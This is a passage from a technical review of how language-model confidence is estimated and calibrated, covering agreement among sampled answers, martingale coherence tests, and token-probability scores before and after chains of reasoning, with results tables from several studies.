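| Dataset | Average accuracy | Error if always certain | Error of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| PolyMath (eight languages) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| TriviaQA | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| WebQuestions | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

Agreement was much better than constant certainty on every dataset. But errors of 0.12 to 0.20 are too large for anyone to treat an agreement score on a factual question as a probability without checking it first.

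Zollo and colleagues score a single sampled response, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues score the most common answer, and this choice affects the calibration error. In the example where 60% of responses are right, a right response gets a confidence of 0.60 and a wrong one gets 0.04. Scoring a single response therefore gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.04, or about 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the most common answer.

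The 100 further responses were also sampled at a lower temperature, 0.7 rather than the 1 used in the earlier experiments, which could offset underconfidence or worsen overconfidence. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that fixed temperatures tend to give miscalibrated confidence in an answer's meaning, and they recommended fitting the temperature instead.

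### When wrong answers agree

The clearest failures come from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that gpt-4.1 had the highest average agreement on it, 0.89, and the weakest rank correlation between agreement and correctness, 0.20. Across all the models and datasets in the study, the correlation never exceeded 0.6. Because each answer is either right or wrong, even a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a correlation of only about 0.58, so a maximum of 0.6 is not by itself evidence of poor calibration.

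The error rate is stronger evidence of miscalibration. Where more than 80% of gpt-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, whereas a calibrated model would be wrong less than 20% of the time. Some of the answers may have agreed because the model favored a position in the list of options, since shuffling the options cut the majority's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.29 in one check. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, warns against treating the 48% as precise, because students on a graduate course submitted the runs separately and nobody logged the exact model versions.

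Althoubi's own experiment isolates the effect of reasoning. Qwen3 models can answer with reasoning switched on or off, using the same weights. Althoubi drew eight responses to each of 1,171 problems in both modes and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n responses are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the measure is:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

With five wrong responses, three saying 12 and the others saying 15 and 18, C is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons, which covered two models and five datasets. Six of them are:

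| Dataset | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes produced at least two wrong answers. This comparison matters because the problems a model still gets wrong with reasoning are probably harder, which could have explained the increase. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the responses were right also fell, from 37% to 14% on average.

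These results suggest why reasoning can make agreement among samples either understate or overstate accuracy. If mistakes are scattered over many wrong numbers, as the base models' apparently were on GSM8K, the right answer can be the most common one with only a modest share of the samples, so agreement is too low. Agreement is too high when a model keeps making the same mistake. A developer needs some correct answers to compare against to tell which case applies. The tests with reasoning switched on or off only covered models up to 32 billion parameters, so the balance between these effects could be different in the leading commercial models.

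### An average over questions

Even perfect calibration provides little information about any single question. Suppose the most common answer gets 70% of the draws on each of 100 questions and is right on 70 of them. On the other 30, drawing more samples will only confirm the wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) documents this on hard science problems and finds that agreement among a few samples does not identify which problems are affected.

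*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains the difficulty in terms of a margin, the probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. As the number of samples grows, the most common answer becomes almost certain to be right if the margin is positive and almost certain to be wrong if it is negative. The samples show how far the leading answer is ahead but not whether it is right, so they aren't enough to determine the sign of the margin. Measuring how often the margin is negative requires labelled questions.

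Averages can also hide differences between kinds of question. Suppose 50 of the 100 questions are about geography and the model gets 45 of them right, and the other 50 are about medicine and it gets 25 right. The agreement score of 0.7 is calibrated for the whole set, but too low for geography and too high for medicine. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that their mechanism should also produce calibration within each group if the model can easily tell which group a question belongs to. Their base models were calibrated on several datasets separately. But even for a small group, calibration is measured as an average over the questions in it.

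An answer distribution can be calibrated without being a posterior over the correct answer. If "yes" is the right answer to 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions, a model could answer "yes" in 70% of its draws on every question, regardless of the question's content. Its top answer would always have a confidence of 0.7 and be right 70% of the time, so its calibration would be perfect. A posterior would depend on the question's content, and for someone who knows the subject, the probability of "yes" would be close to 0 or 1 on most questions.

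These experiments also show calibration only for the most common answer. A model could correctly give Paris a probability of 0.70 and still split the remaining 0.30 wrongly between Lyon and Marseille, which would distort its semantic entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect their mechanism to calibrate the whole distribution, because there are too many possible reweightings for a model to learn them all. The experiments do not test coherence either, since none of them examines how a model's answers change when it receives new evidence.

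## Testing whether a model's answers are coherent

The second claim in the posterior reading is that a model's forecasts are coherent. Coherence concerns how the forecasts fit together, so researchers can test it without knowing which answers are right.

### Exchangeability and the martingale property

A predictor treats observations as exchangeable if it gives the same probability to every ordering of them. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over a coin's bias does this. The probability of two heads followed by a tail is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the probability of a tail followed by two heads is also 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Exchangeability is the right assumption whenever order carries no information, as with the patients in a clinical trial.

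Any Bayesian who regards the observations as independent draws from a distribution with an unknown parameter θ must treat them as exchangeable:

p(z₁, …, zₙ) = ∫ p(z₁ | θ) × … × p(zₙ | θ) · p(θ) dθ

Reordering the factors doesn't change their product, so reordering the observations doesn't change the integral. De Finetti's theorem proves the converse. If a predictor treats an infinite sequence as exchangeable, it makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian with some prior over some θ, even if nobody programmed a prior into it.

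The martingale property, which forbids made-up data from shifting a forecast on average, follows from exchangeability. Formally, for every k:

p(next observation = z | data) = p(observation k steps ahead = z | data)

Swapping the next observation with a later one does not change the probability of the whole sequence, so the two must have the same distribution. The predictor forecasts the later one by averaging over everything that might come in between. If we simulate those intermediate observations, the average of the resulting forecasts must therefore equal the original forecast.

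A predictor can have the martingale property without treating the data as exchangeable. Take a forgetful learner who starts with a forecast of 0.5 for heads and moves it a fifth of the way towards each new toss. A head raises the forecast to 0.6 and a tail lowers it to 0.4, so the average, weighted by the learner's own forecast, stays at 0.5. At every later step, the average next forecast likewise equals the current one. But the forecast depends on the order of the tosses, since it is 0.48 after a head then a tail and 0.52 after a tail then a head. Passing the martingale test therefore doesn't show that a model is a Bayesian predictor of exchangeable data, although failing it shows that the model isn't.

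### A posterior from simulated draws

The simulation method that distinguished the fair coin from the envelope coin yields a posterior for any model with the martingale property. Each simulated sequence starts from the same data and runs until the model's forecast settles, as a theorem by Joseph Doob guarantees it will. The forecasts settle on different values in different runs, and the distribution of those values is the martingale posterior. For a Bayesian predicting coin tosses, it equals the ordinary posterior over the coin's bias.

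The spread of the martingale posterior is epistemic. Each settled value describes one fully specified coin, and enough real tosses would show which coin is the right one. The randomness of that coin's tosses would remain. If θ∞ is the settled probability of heads, the variance of the next toss splits accordingly:

Var(next toss) = Var(θ∞) + E[ θ∞(1 − θ∞) ]

With a uniform prior and one observed head, the forecast probability of heads is 2/3 and the total variance of the next toss is 2/9, of which 1/18 (0.056) is epistemic and 1/6 is aleatoric. After three heads in four tosses, the forecast and the total variance are the same, but the epistemic part has fallen to 2/63 (0.032).

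If the forecasts do not have the martingale property, they change for reasons unrelated to the data. The values they settle on then partly reflect how the model continues long lists, so their spread no longer measures the information the model lacked at the start.

### The first tests on language models

Falck and colleagues gave models data from a known source, had them continue it, and checked two consequences of the martingale property. The average outcome should be the same at every position in the continuation, and the correlation between two outcomes should not depend on how far apart they are. The second check detects models whose draws depend mainly on the last few outcomes. For each check, they calculated the range in which a Bayesian model's result would fall 95% of the time.

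The simplest data were 50 outcomes of 0 or 1, where the probability of a 1 was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. When the models added 25 outcomes, most results fell within the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they added 100, results fell outside that range more often. Across these experiments, GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 but worse than the largest GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain the difference.

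Failure on long sequences is weaker evidence than failure on short ones. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each draw, for example by drifting into another kind of text, the chance that it goes wrong at least once is 22% over 25 draws and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short sequences.

With the other two kinds of data, models failed even on short sequences. The first was 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on −1, which the models extended by 50. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian model in other settings. The second was 80 fictional patient records in plain language, in which patients had a 70% chance of a disease if they had a certain symptom and a 30% chance if they did not. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each added 40 patients, and both failed.

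Another check measured epistemic uncertainty by the spread of estimates across simulated sequences, which for a Bayesian model should halve when the amount of data quadruples. For 0-or-1 outcomes with equal probabilities, the spread shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5's spread was also too narrow when data were scarce. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

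These results rule out exact Bayesian prediction in the models tested, all of which are now old, but they don't show how much the departures matter. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the departures by the extra log loss compared with a Bayesian forecast. It proves that this extra loss, averaged over orderings of the same data, equals the extra loss of the order-averaged forecast plus a term for using just one ordering. After one head and one tail, a Bayesian with a uniform prior forecasts 0.5, while the forgetful learner forecasts 0.48 or 0.52, depending on the order. The learner's forecasts average to 0.5, the same as the Bayesian's, so all of its extra loss, about 0.001 bits, comes from order.

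After 256 outcomes of 0 or 1, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per prediction and Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.011, compared with an entropy of 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Chlon and colleagues calculated both figures after mixing 1% uniform guessing into the forecasts to avoid infinite losses. They conclude that a model can violate exchangeability and still predict nearly as well as a Bayesian.

That is a good defence of the models as forecasters, but a weaker one of using them to measure epistemic uncertainty. The smaller model's probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average. After 256 tosses, a Bayesian's remaining uncertainty about a coin's bias has a standard deviation of at most about 3 points. Errors of that size hardly affect a bet on the next toss, but they are as large as the spread that a martingale posterior would need to show.

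### Answering one question a hundred times

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test, previously used on synthetic data, to ordinary multiple-choice questions. Their method, prompted predictive resampling, has a model write a list of 100 answers to the same question, so each answer can depend on the earlier ones. Because each question had only four or five options, they could calculate the exact probability of every option from the logits at each position.

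When Llama-3.1-8B answered a CommonsenseQA question in this way, its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers, violating the martingale property, and then stabilized. Kim and colleagues liken the early answers to the "burn-in" of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of sampling from complicated distributions in which statisticians discard the first draws because they depend on the starting point. On this interpretation, the model has a coherent belief but needs a few answers to reach it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model's own answers summarize its uncertainty, with more agreement among them signaling more confidence.

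They tried two ways to remove the drift. Answer seeding first draws one or five fresh samples from an ordinary prompt and then puts them at the head of the list. The other way is fine-tuning, with a loss that makes the model's forecast of an early answer match its forecast of an answer up to five places later:

loss = cross-entropy(later forecast, earlier forecast)

Training treats the later forecast as a fixed target and changes only the earlier one, and the loss never uses the correct answers. Kim and colleagues prove that if the divergence between any two such forecasts is at most ε, the average drift is at most a constant times √ε. Both methods reduced drift in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on three sets of questions. Fine-tuning reduced it more, and using both methods worked best.

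The effect on accuracy and calibration was mixed. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with calibration error first and accuracy in brackets:

| Source of the probabilities | TinyMMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.246 (61.2%) | 0.125 (80.5%) | 0.107 (78.0%) |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 0.176 (46.0%) | 0.162 (62.6%) | 0.127 (50.0%) |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 0.128 (61.2%) | 0.126 (80.7%) | 0.197 (78.0%) |
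| Fine-tuned model, five seeds | 0.157 (62.2%) | 0.085 (80.5%) | 0.067 (77.0%) |

With five seed answers, calibration error fell by almost half on TinyMMLU, barely changed on ARC-Challenge, and nearly doubled on CommonsenseQA. TinyMMLU has only 100 questions and the other two samples had 200 each, so small differences mean little. But OLMo-3-7B's error also fell on TinyMMLU, from 0.335 to 0.151, and rose on CommonsenseQA, from 0.184 to 0.236. After fine-tuning with five seeds, OLMo's error was only slightly lower than with the ordinary prompt on each dataset.

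The accuracy figures are a problem for the burn-in interpretation. Without seeds, the distribution from the long list favoured the right option on only half of the CommonsenseQA questions, compared with 78% for an ordinary prompt. If the list had been converging on the model's true belief, that belief would be much less accurate than the model's first answer. Kim and colleagues also argue that seeding leaves the average settled belief unchanged. An unchanged average would have favoured the same options and given the same accuracy, but five seeds raised accuracy from 50% to 78%. The seeds seem to have moved the list's distribution back towards the ordinary answer distribution.

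### What stable forecasts leave open

A model's average probabilities can be stable across positions even if it lacks the martingale property. For example, if a model picks A or B with equal probability for its first answer and then alternates, half the answers at every position will be A across many lists. But when the first answer is A, the model gives A a probability of 0 for the second answer and 1 for the third, and the martingale property requires these to be equal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the property, and their prompt for OLMo-3-7B forbids repeating patterns.

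Their main measure of drift comes closer to testing the property itself, because it compares near and distant forecasts after particular histories of up to eight answers. It samples these histories from the five most likely of each length, so it provides little evidence about how the model behaves after unusual ones.

Another difficulty is that the instructions tell the model to draw every answer independently and ignore its previous answers. A model that followed them would have no drift, but its forecast would never change, so every list would settle on the same distribution and the martingale posterior would have no spread. Low drift after fine-tuning could therefore mean that the model has learned to ignore the list, in which case the test would provide no information about epistemic uncertainty. In the coin experiments, by contrast, a good predictor had to use earlier outcomes because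 they were evidence about the coin.

The property also does not guarantee accuracy, since a coherent learner can be confidently wrong. Kim and colleagues draw this conclusion from their calibration figures, which did not improve steadily as drift fell.

They also tried the method on worked solutions, using OLMo-3.1-32B on grade-school mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They converted each solution and answer into an embedding and compared the average embeddings at positions five apart in the list. The averages differed most at the start and became more alike later. This is only suggestive, because solutions that grew repetitive in style would produce the same pattern.

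### Recovering a known posterior

A stricter test compares a model's probabilities with a posterior that the researcher can calculate. It tests both coherence and accuracy, because the calculated posterior is the correct result of applying Bayes' rule to the evidence in the prompt. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) ran this test on two small OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1-mini, using 520 simulated scenarios with three possible states each. Dixon recorded the probability each model gave to the response representing each state. Fresh samples at temperature 1 would occur with these same probabilities, so the results are also relevant to answer frequencies.

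When the probabilities were read directly as a posterior, their entropy had almost no correlation (about −0.001) with the entropy of the exact posterior, so the spread of a model's answers did not indicate how uncertain the model should have been.

Dixon then used 240 scenarios to fit a conversion from the model's probabilities to the exact posterior, and tested it on 100 others. The correlation rose to 0.742. The average remaining error, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, was about 0.04 for both models, roughly the divergence between an even split and a 75/25 split. The raw probabilities evidently contained information about the posterior, but extracting it required a few hundred cases with known posteriors, which few users have for their own questions.

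Training can bring a model's behaviour closer to Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Gemma-2 9B on a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. After each of five rounds, the assistant sees which flight the user wanted, and a Bayesian program computes both the posterior over the preferences and the best recommendation.

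The original model agreed with the Bayesian program about a third of the time, which is chance level. Agreement rose to 69% after fine-tuning on the flights users actually wanted, and to 84% after fine-tuning on the Bayesian program's recommendations. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either fine-tuned version, as exchangeability requires. The program's recommendations are probably better training data because they reflect what the evidence supports at each stage, while the user's choice may depend on preferences that the evidence has not yet revealed.

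Agreement on the best flight is a poor measure of spread, because a model that put all its probability on that flight every time would score 100%. A better measure is the correlation between the entropy of the model's probabilities over the three flights and the entropy of the program's, which is high when the model's probabilities are more spread out in the same cases as the program's. This correlation was 0.61 for the version trained on the program's recommendations and 0.30 for the other version, although both gave more probability to their top choice than the program did.

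Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict the program's posterior from the activity of each layer of the network. From the middle layers onwards, the classifiers recovered the posterior fairly well for the version trained on the program's recommendations and less well for the other version. But their accuracy in a given case did not predict how closely the model's probabilities over flights matched the program's. A model can therefore encode much of the right posterior internally while giving answer probabilities that don't match it.

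### Removing evidence

If answers come from a posterior, removing evidence should make them more varied on average. A single question can be an exception, since one misleading sentence may make a confident reader uncertain. Van Buuren (2026) tested this prediction in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*. The idea comes from multiple imputation, a statistical method that fills in missing data several times at random and uses the differences between the completed datasets to measure the uncertainty caused by the gaps.

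The experiment used 400 questions from SQuAD, in which each answer is a phrase in an accompanying paragraph. GPT-4o-mini answered each question ten times with the full paragraph, with shortened versions, and with no paragraph. Average entropy rose steadily as the text shrank, and was about 80% lower with the full paragraph than with none.

Van Buuren argues that the agreement score fails this test because it stays high while accuracy collapses. The main example is 148 questions whose answers varied without the paragraph but agreed with one another when it was included. Without the paragraph, accuracy on these questions was 0.05 and the agreement score was 0.52. That score is far too high as a probability of being right, but it must have fallen from 1 when the paragraph was removed. Van Buuren chose questions whose entropy with the full paragraph was at most 0.05, which for ten answers is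 possible only if all ten agree. Entropy predicted accuracy somewhat better than agreement did. With half the paragraph, it explained 24% of the variation in accuracy across all 400 questions, against 19% for agreement.

On 41 of the 400 questions, the model gave the right answer with the paragraph and the same wrong answer nearly every time without it. For example, when a question about American football asked what AFC stands for, the model gave the name of Asian soccer's governing body. These failures are more relevant to the third claim, about accuracy, than to coherence, because a Bayesian with a strong prior for the wrong answer would respond the same way.

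### Rewording the question

A belief about the capital of France should not depend on how someone phrases the question. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models meet this standard, using GPT-3.5, the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, and 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets. They wrote several paraphrases of each question, sampled answers to each paraphrase, and separated the variation in meaning within each wording from the variation between wordings.

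They calculated that, with two wordings and six answers to each, differences between wordings would account for about 17% of the variation in answers by chance alone. On TriviaQA, the share was 34% for the base version of Llama 2 and 38% for the chat version. On Natural Questions, it was 26% for the base version and 32% for the chat version. Both versions were therefore sensitive to wording, and the chat version was more so.

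Whether a shift in the answers is coherent depends on what the posterior is over. In the account by Xie and colleagues, the unknown is the kind of text the model is continuing. Wording is then evidence, because quiz shows and textbooks phrase questions differently, so a paraphrase could coherently shift the answers. If the unknown is instead the correct answer, a paraphrase adds no evidence and the answers should not shift. The experiment therefore counts against reading the answer distribution for one wording as a posterior over the correct answer, though it could still be a posterior over something else.

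Spreading a fixed number of samples over several wordings of a question also made semantic entropy better at separating right answers from wrong ones. With twelve answers per question from GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.801 when all twelve came from one wording and 0.831 when three came from each of four wordings. Cox and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination, so the increase doesn't show that agreement across wordings is any closer to the chance of being right.

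Dixon's later tests, which used only 24 scenarios, suggest that the order of a prompt may matter more than its wording. After conversion to a posterior, the two models' probabilities stayed within a preset margin for 94% and 100% of paraphrases. When Dixon moved the evidence ahead of the definitions of the states, without changing the information in the prompt, those figures fell to 71% and 81%.

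### Beliefs and decisions

An agent's beliefs should also fit its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, tested this on four medical tasks, such as diagnosing heart disease from an electrocardiogram. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4 Scout and GPT-5, the last at two levels of reasoning.

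Their main test needs no assumption about how the model weighs different mistakes. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.4 for each of many patients, but diagnoses the condition more often in those who have it. If 0.4 were the belief behind its diagnoses, knowing whether a patient had the condition would not help predict the model's diagnosis. Here it does help, so 0.4 can't be that belief, and the model must be using information about the patients that the 0.4 doesn't reflect.

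All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often only slightly. Knowing the true condition improved predictions of the model's choice by 0 to 23%, measured by log loss. Some of this improvement could arise because the model reacts to details in the patient's record for reasons other than the probability of disease. When Yamin and colleagues controlled for the patient's record, the improvement was still significant in 12 of the 16 combinations.

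A weaker requirement is that a higher stated probability should make the model more likely to diagnose the condition relative to ruling it out. This held in every case except Llama-4 Scout on the diabetes task. Choices that involved deferring broke the corresponding rule more often, although GPT-5 with high reasoning never broke it. These results bear on the first claim because they test whether a number obtained from the model can be treated as its belief. They cover only stated probabilities, so answer frequencies would need a separate test.

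Yamin and colleagues included one test that measures only coherence, applying the logic of the martingale property to real information. To be coherent, a model's probability of disease for a patient of unknown age must equal the average of its probabilities for each age group, weighted by the probability it assigns to each group. If it gives 0.5 for patients over 60 and 0.2 for younger ones, and treats the two groups as equally likely, it should give 0.35 when the age is unknown. The models typically missed this average by much more than a random forest did. The random forest, a standard statistical predictor, was trained on the true frequencies. No model was consistently the most coherent, and the models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities were not reliably more coherent than the others.

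## Confidence from token probabilities

Repeated sampling estimates probabilities that a language model has already computed. For a short, direct answer, token probabilities give the same number without sampling error when they are available. After a long chain of reasoning, the two methods can give very different results.

### Scoring an answer

The simplest confidence score is the one for multiple-choice questions. The researcher lists options A to D in the prompt, requests one letter, and reads the probability the model gives each letter as the next token. Suppose A has probability 0.42, B has 0.12, C has 0.04 and D has 0.02, while words such as "The" and "Sure" have the other 0.40. Dividing A's probability by the four letters' total of 0.60 gives A a confidence of 0.70.

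That is how often the model would choose A if it could output only a letter. If it could write freely, and every response starting with "The" or "Sure" went on to choose B, it would choose A only 42% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that post-trained models tend to open with words like "Certainly" and their first-token probabilities match accuracy poorly.

The score for a free-text answer is the product of its token probabilities. In the capital example, "Paris" scores 0.55 and "It's Paris" scores 0.15. The product shrinks quickly as responses get longer. If every token has probability 0.99, a response of 286 tokens has probability 0.06, and one of 2,403 tokens has probability 3 × 10⁻¹¹. In tests by Müller and colleagues, these were the average lengths on the datasets with the shortest and longest responses. One score they tested multiplies together a confidence for each token,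 and it was close to zero for all long responses, whether they were correct or not.

Length normalization corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the T token probabilities:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

"It's Paris" now scores √0.15 = 0.39. But the normalized scores of the six possible strings in the capital example add up to 1.58, so they can't be the probabilities of those strings. A normalized score may still be useful for ranking answers, or as a confidence score if someone checks its calibration.

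A geometric mean is more sensitive to a single unlikely token than an ordinary average. If nine tokens have probability 0.99 and one has probability 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.90 and the geometric mean is 0.79. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that the geometric mean often gave better confidence estimates, which suggests an occasional unlikely step is a sign of a wrong answer.

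### Probability split among wordings

The probability of a string can be much lower than the probability of its meaning. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Tom Sawyer* and answers "Mark Twain" 30% of the time, "Samuel Clemens" (Twain's real name) 25% of the time and "Herman Melville" 45% of the time. Melville is the most probable string, but Twain is the most probable author, at 55%. Holtzman and colleagues (2021) called this effect surface form competition. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026), even a difference in capitalization, as between "Paris" and "PARIS", can split the probability.

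Katz reduces the problem by fixing the answer format in the prompt, matching the spaces that the model's tokens normally include, and checking the results with several formats. Having the model answer with an option letter largely avoids the problem, but this only works for multiple-choice questions.

### The link with sampling

Adding the probabilities of all the strings s that express an answer a gives the answer's exact probability:

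p(a | x) = Σ_{s in a} p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x, s₁) × …

Here x is the prompt and s₁, s₂, … are the tokens of one string. For Paris, the sum is 0.70. The share of "Paris" among fresh samples estimates this sum. If a model answers directly, the two differ only because of sampling error and any mistakes in grouping answers by meaning.

The settings must match as well, since samples drawn at temperature 0.5 do not estimate a sum of temperature-1 probabilities.

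Reading the probabilities is more efficient than counting sampled answers when an answer has only a few likely wordings. If "Paris" and "It's Paris" have each appeared once, adding their probabilities shows that Paris has a probability of at least 0.70. Counting answers in ten samples would give only a rough estimate. This advantage disappears for paragraph-length responses because each string has a tiny probability and there are too many to list.

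### One chain out of many

When a model reasons before it answers, the sum has to include every chain of reasoning r that the model might write:

p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

Sampling whole responses estimates this sum because each response includes a newly drawn chain. A token probability read after one chain gives only p(a | x, r) for that chain.

Suppose half of the chains lead to answer A and half to answer B, and at the end of each chain the model gives its answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. Then:

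p(A | x) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

The answer token's probability after one chain of thought gives a confidence of 0.99, but A and B are equally common across many sampled responses. The answer distribution has an entropy of 1 bit, of which only 0.08 bits remain once a chain is complete. The other 0.92 bits come from variation in which chain the model writes.

Averaging the answer-token probabilities over many chains would recover the 0.5 but would be hardly more precise than counting answers. With K chains, the standard error is 0.49/√K for averaging and 0.50/√K for counting.

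A probability read after a chain of reasoning can differ from the sampled frequency and still be correct. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about the question from uncertainty given the reasoning that the model produced. If a chain includes a check that only the right answer would pass, confidence should be higher after the chain than before it. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore trains a model to estimate, before reasoning, how likely it is to solve the problem and, after reasoning, how likely its particular answer is to be correct. On one set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a calibration error 52.5% lower than with the best method that used a single estimate.

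But the 0.99 in the example can't be calibrated. If only one answer is right, at most half of the responses are right, so the answer-token probability is at least 0.49 too high on average for this question. We can see this without knowing which answer is right. In general, if answer-token confidence averages c over many chains and the most common answer has a share m below c, the average confidence is too high by at least c − m.

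Experiments suggest that confidence often rises during reasoning whether or not the answer is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images and text, on math problems with pictures. It interrupted each chain of reasoning at many points and measured the probability of the model's eventual answer. That probability rose at about the same rate for right and wrong answers, so the rise mostly reflected the model's commitment to an answer.

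After a long chain of reasoning, a model's answer probabilities may vary little. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that final-answer probabilities in reasoning models could be heavily saturated, meaning very close to 1. On two datasets, the study instead stopped the reasoning 95% of the way through, forced an answer, and measured the option probabilities at that point, then rescaled them with a temperature fitted on separate questions.

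*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports a similar problem. Four confidence scores based on token probabilities were mostly above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, while a score based on five sampled answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.75. All four ranked the problems identically because each was a rescaling of the same probabilities. Their correlation with correctness was only 0.17.

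Option probabilities saturate after reasoning in only some models. When Müller and colleagues measured the probabilities of the option letters after a chain of reasoning, gpt-oss and Magistral put nearly all the probability on one option. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 still spread it over several options, and they were usually about as well calibrated as their base models, or better. Müller and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models reason, since gpt-oss and Magistral settled on an option early while the other two compared several. They suspect that training is the underlying cause but could not test this because the training methods are not public.

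### Scoring the whole chain

Another approach is to score all the tokens in a response, including the reasoning. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* reports that scoring the whole response gave lower calibration error than scoring the answer tokens alone for every combination of model and dataset, although some confidence intervals overlapped. Right and wrong responses differed only slightly at any one token, but the differences became clearer when added up over the chain of reasoning.

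This makes sense if the token probabilities in a chain reflect the alternatives to it. If the model could have taken either of two routes with equal probability, the token where they split has a probability of about 0.5, even if every later token has a probability near 1. But a token can also be unlikely because the model could have phrased the same step in several ways, and the score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

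Chain length may also explain a confidence score's good results. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined DeepConf, which discards chains containing stretches of low token confidence before taking a majority vote. In the chains studied, much of what DeepConf detected was an effect of length. Anyone testing such a score should therefore check whether it predicts errors better than token count does.

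### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True) is the probability that a model gives to the word "true" when it judges an answer. It takes three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A new prompt shows the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false.
3. The researcher reads the probability of "true", usually as a share of the total for "true" and "false".

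Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They first found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format, and P(True) turns any question into a true-or-false question of this kind. The method gave encouraging results on a wide range of tasks, and the results improved when the prompt included several of the model's own sampled answers, which gave the model some information about its answer distribution.

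P(True) measures something different from the probability that a model gives an answer. A model that answers heat, fuel and oxygen a third of the time each could correctly assign each a P(True) close to 1, because all three are right. A model could also answer "Paris" 70% of the time and assign it a P(True) of 0.95. The equivalence with sampling still holds for the true-or-false judgment, because if the model replies directly, the share of "true" among repeated replies to that prompt estimates P(True).

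More recent results are much worse. Müller and colleagues found that many post-trained models, including reasoning models, gave P(True) values near 1 for almost any answer, and these values had no meaningful relation to whether the answer was correct.

### Post-training and the chat template

Post-training usually changes the format of the prompt as well as the weights. Chat models receive text in a template that marks which parts come from the user and which from the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects by testing six base models and their post-trained versions, the latter both with and without the template. They read the probabilities of the option letters on MMLU questions and obtained these calibration errors:

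| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template | Share of wrong answers, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

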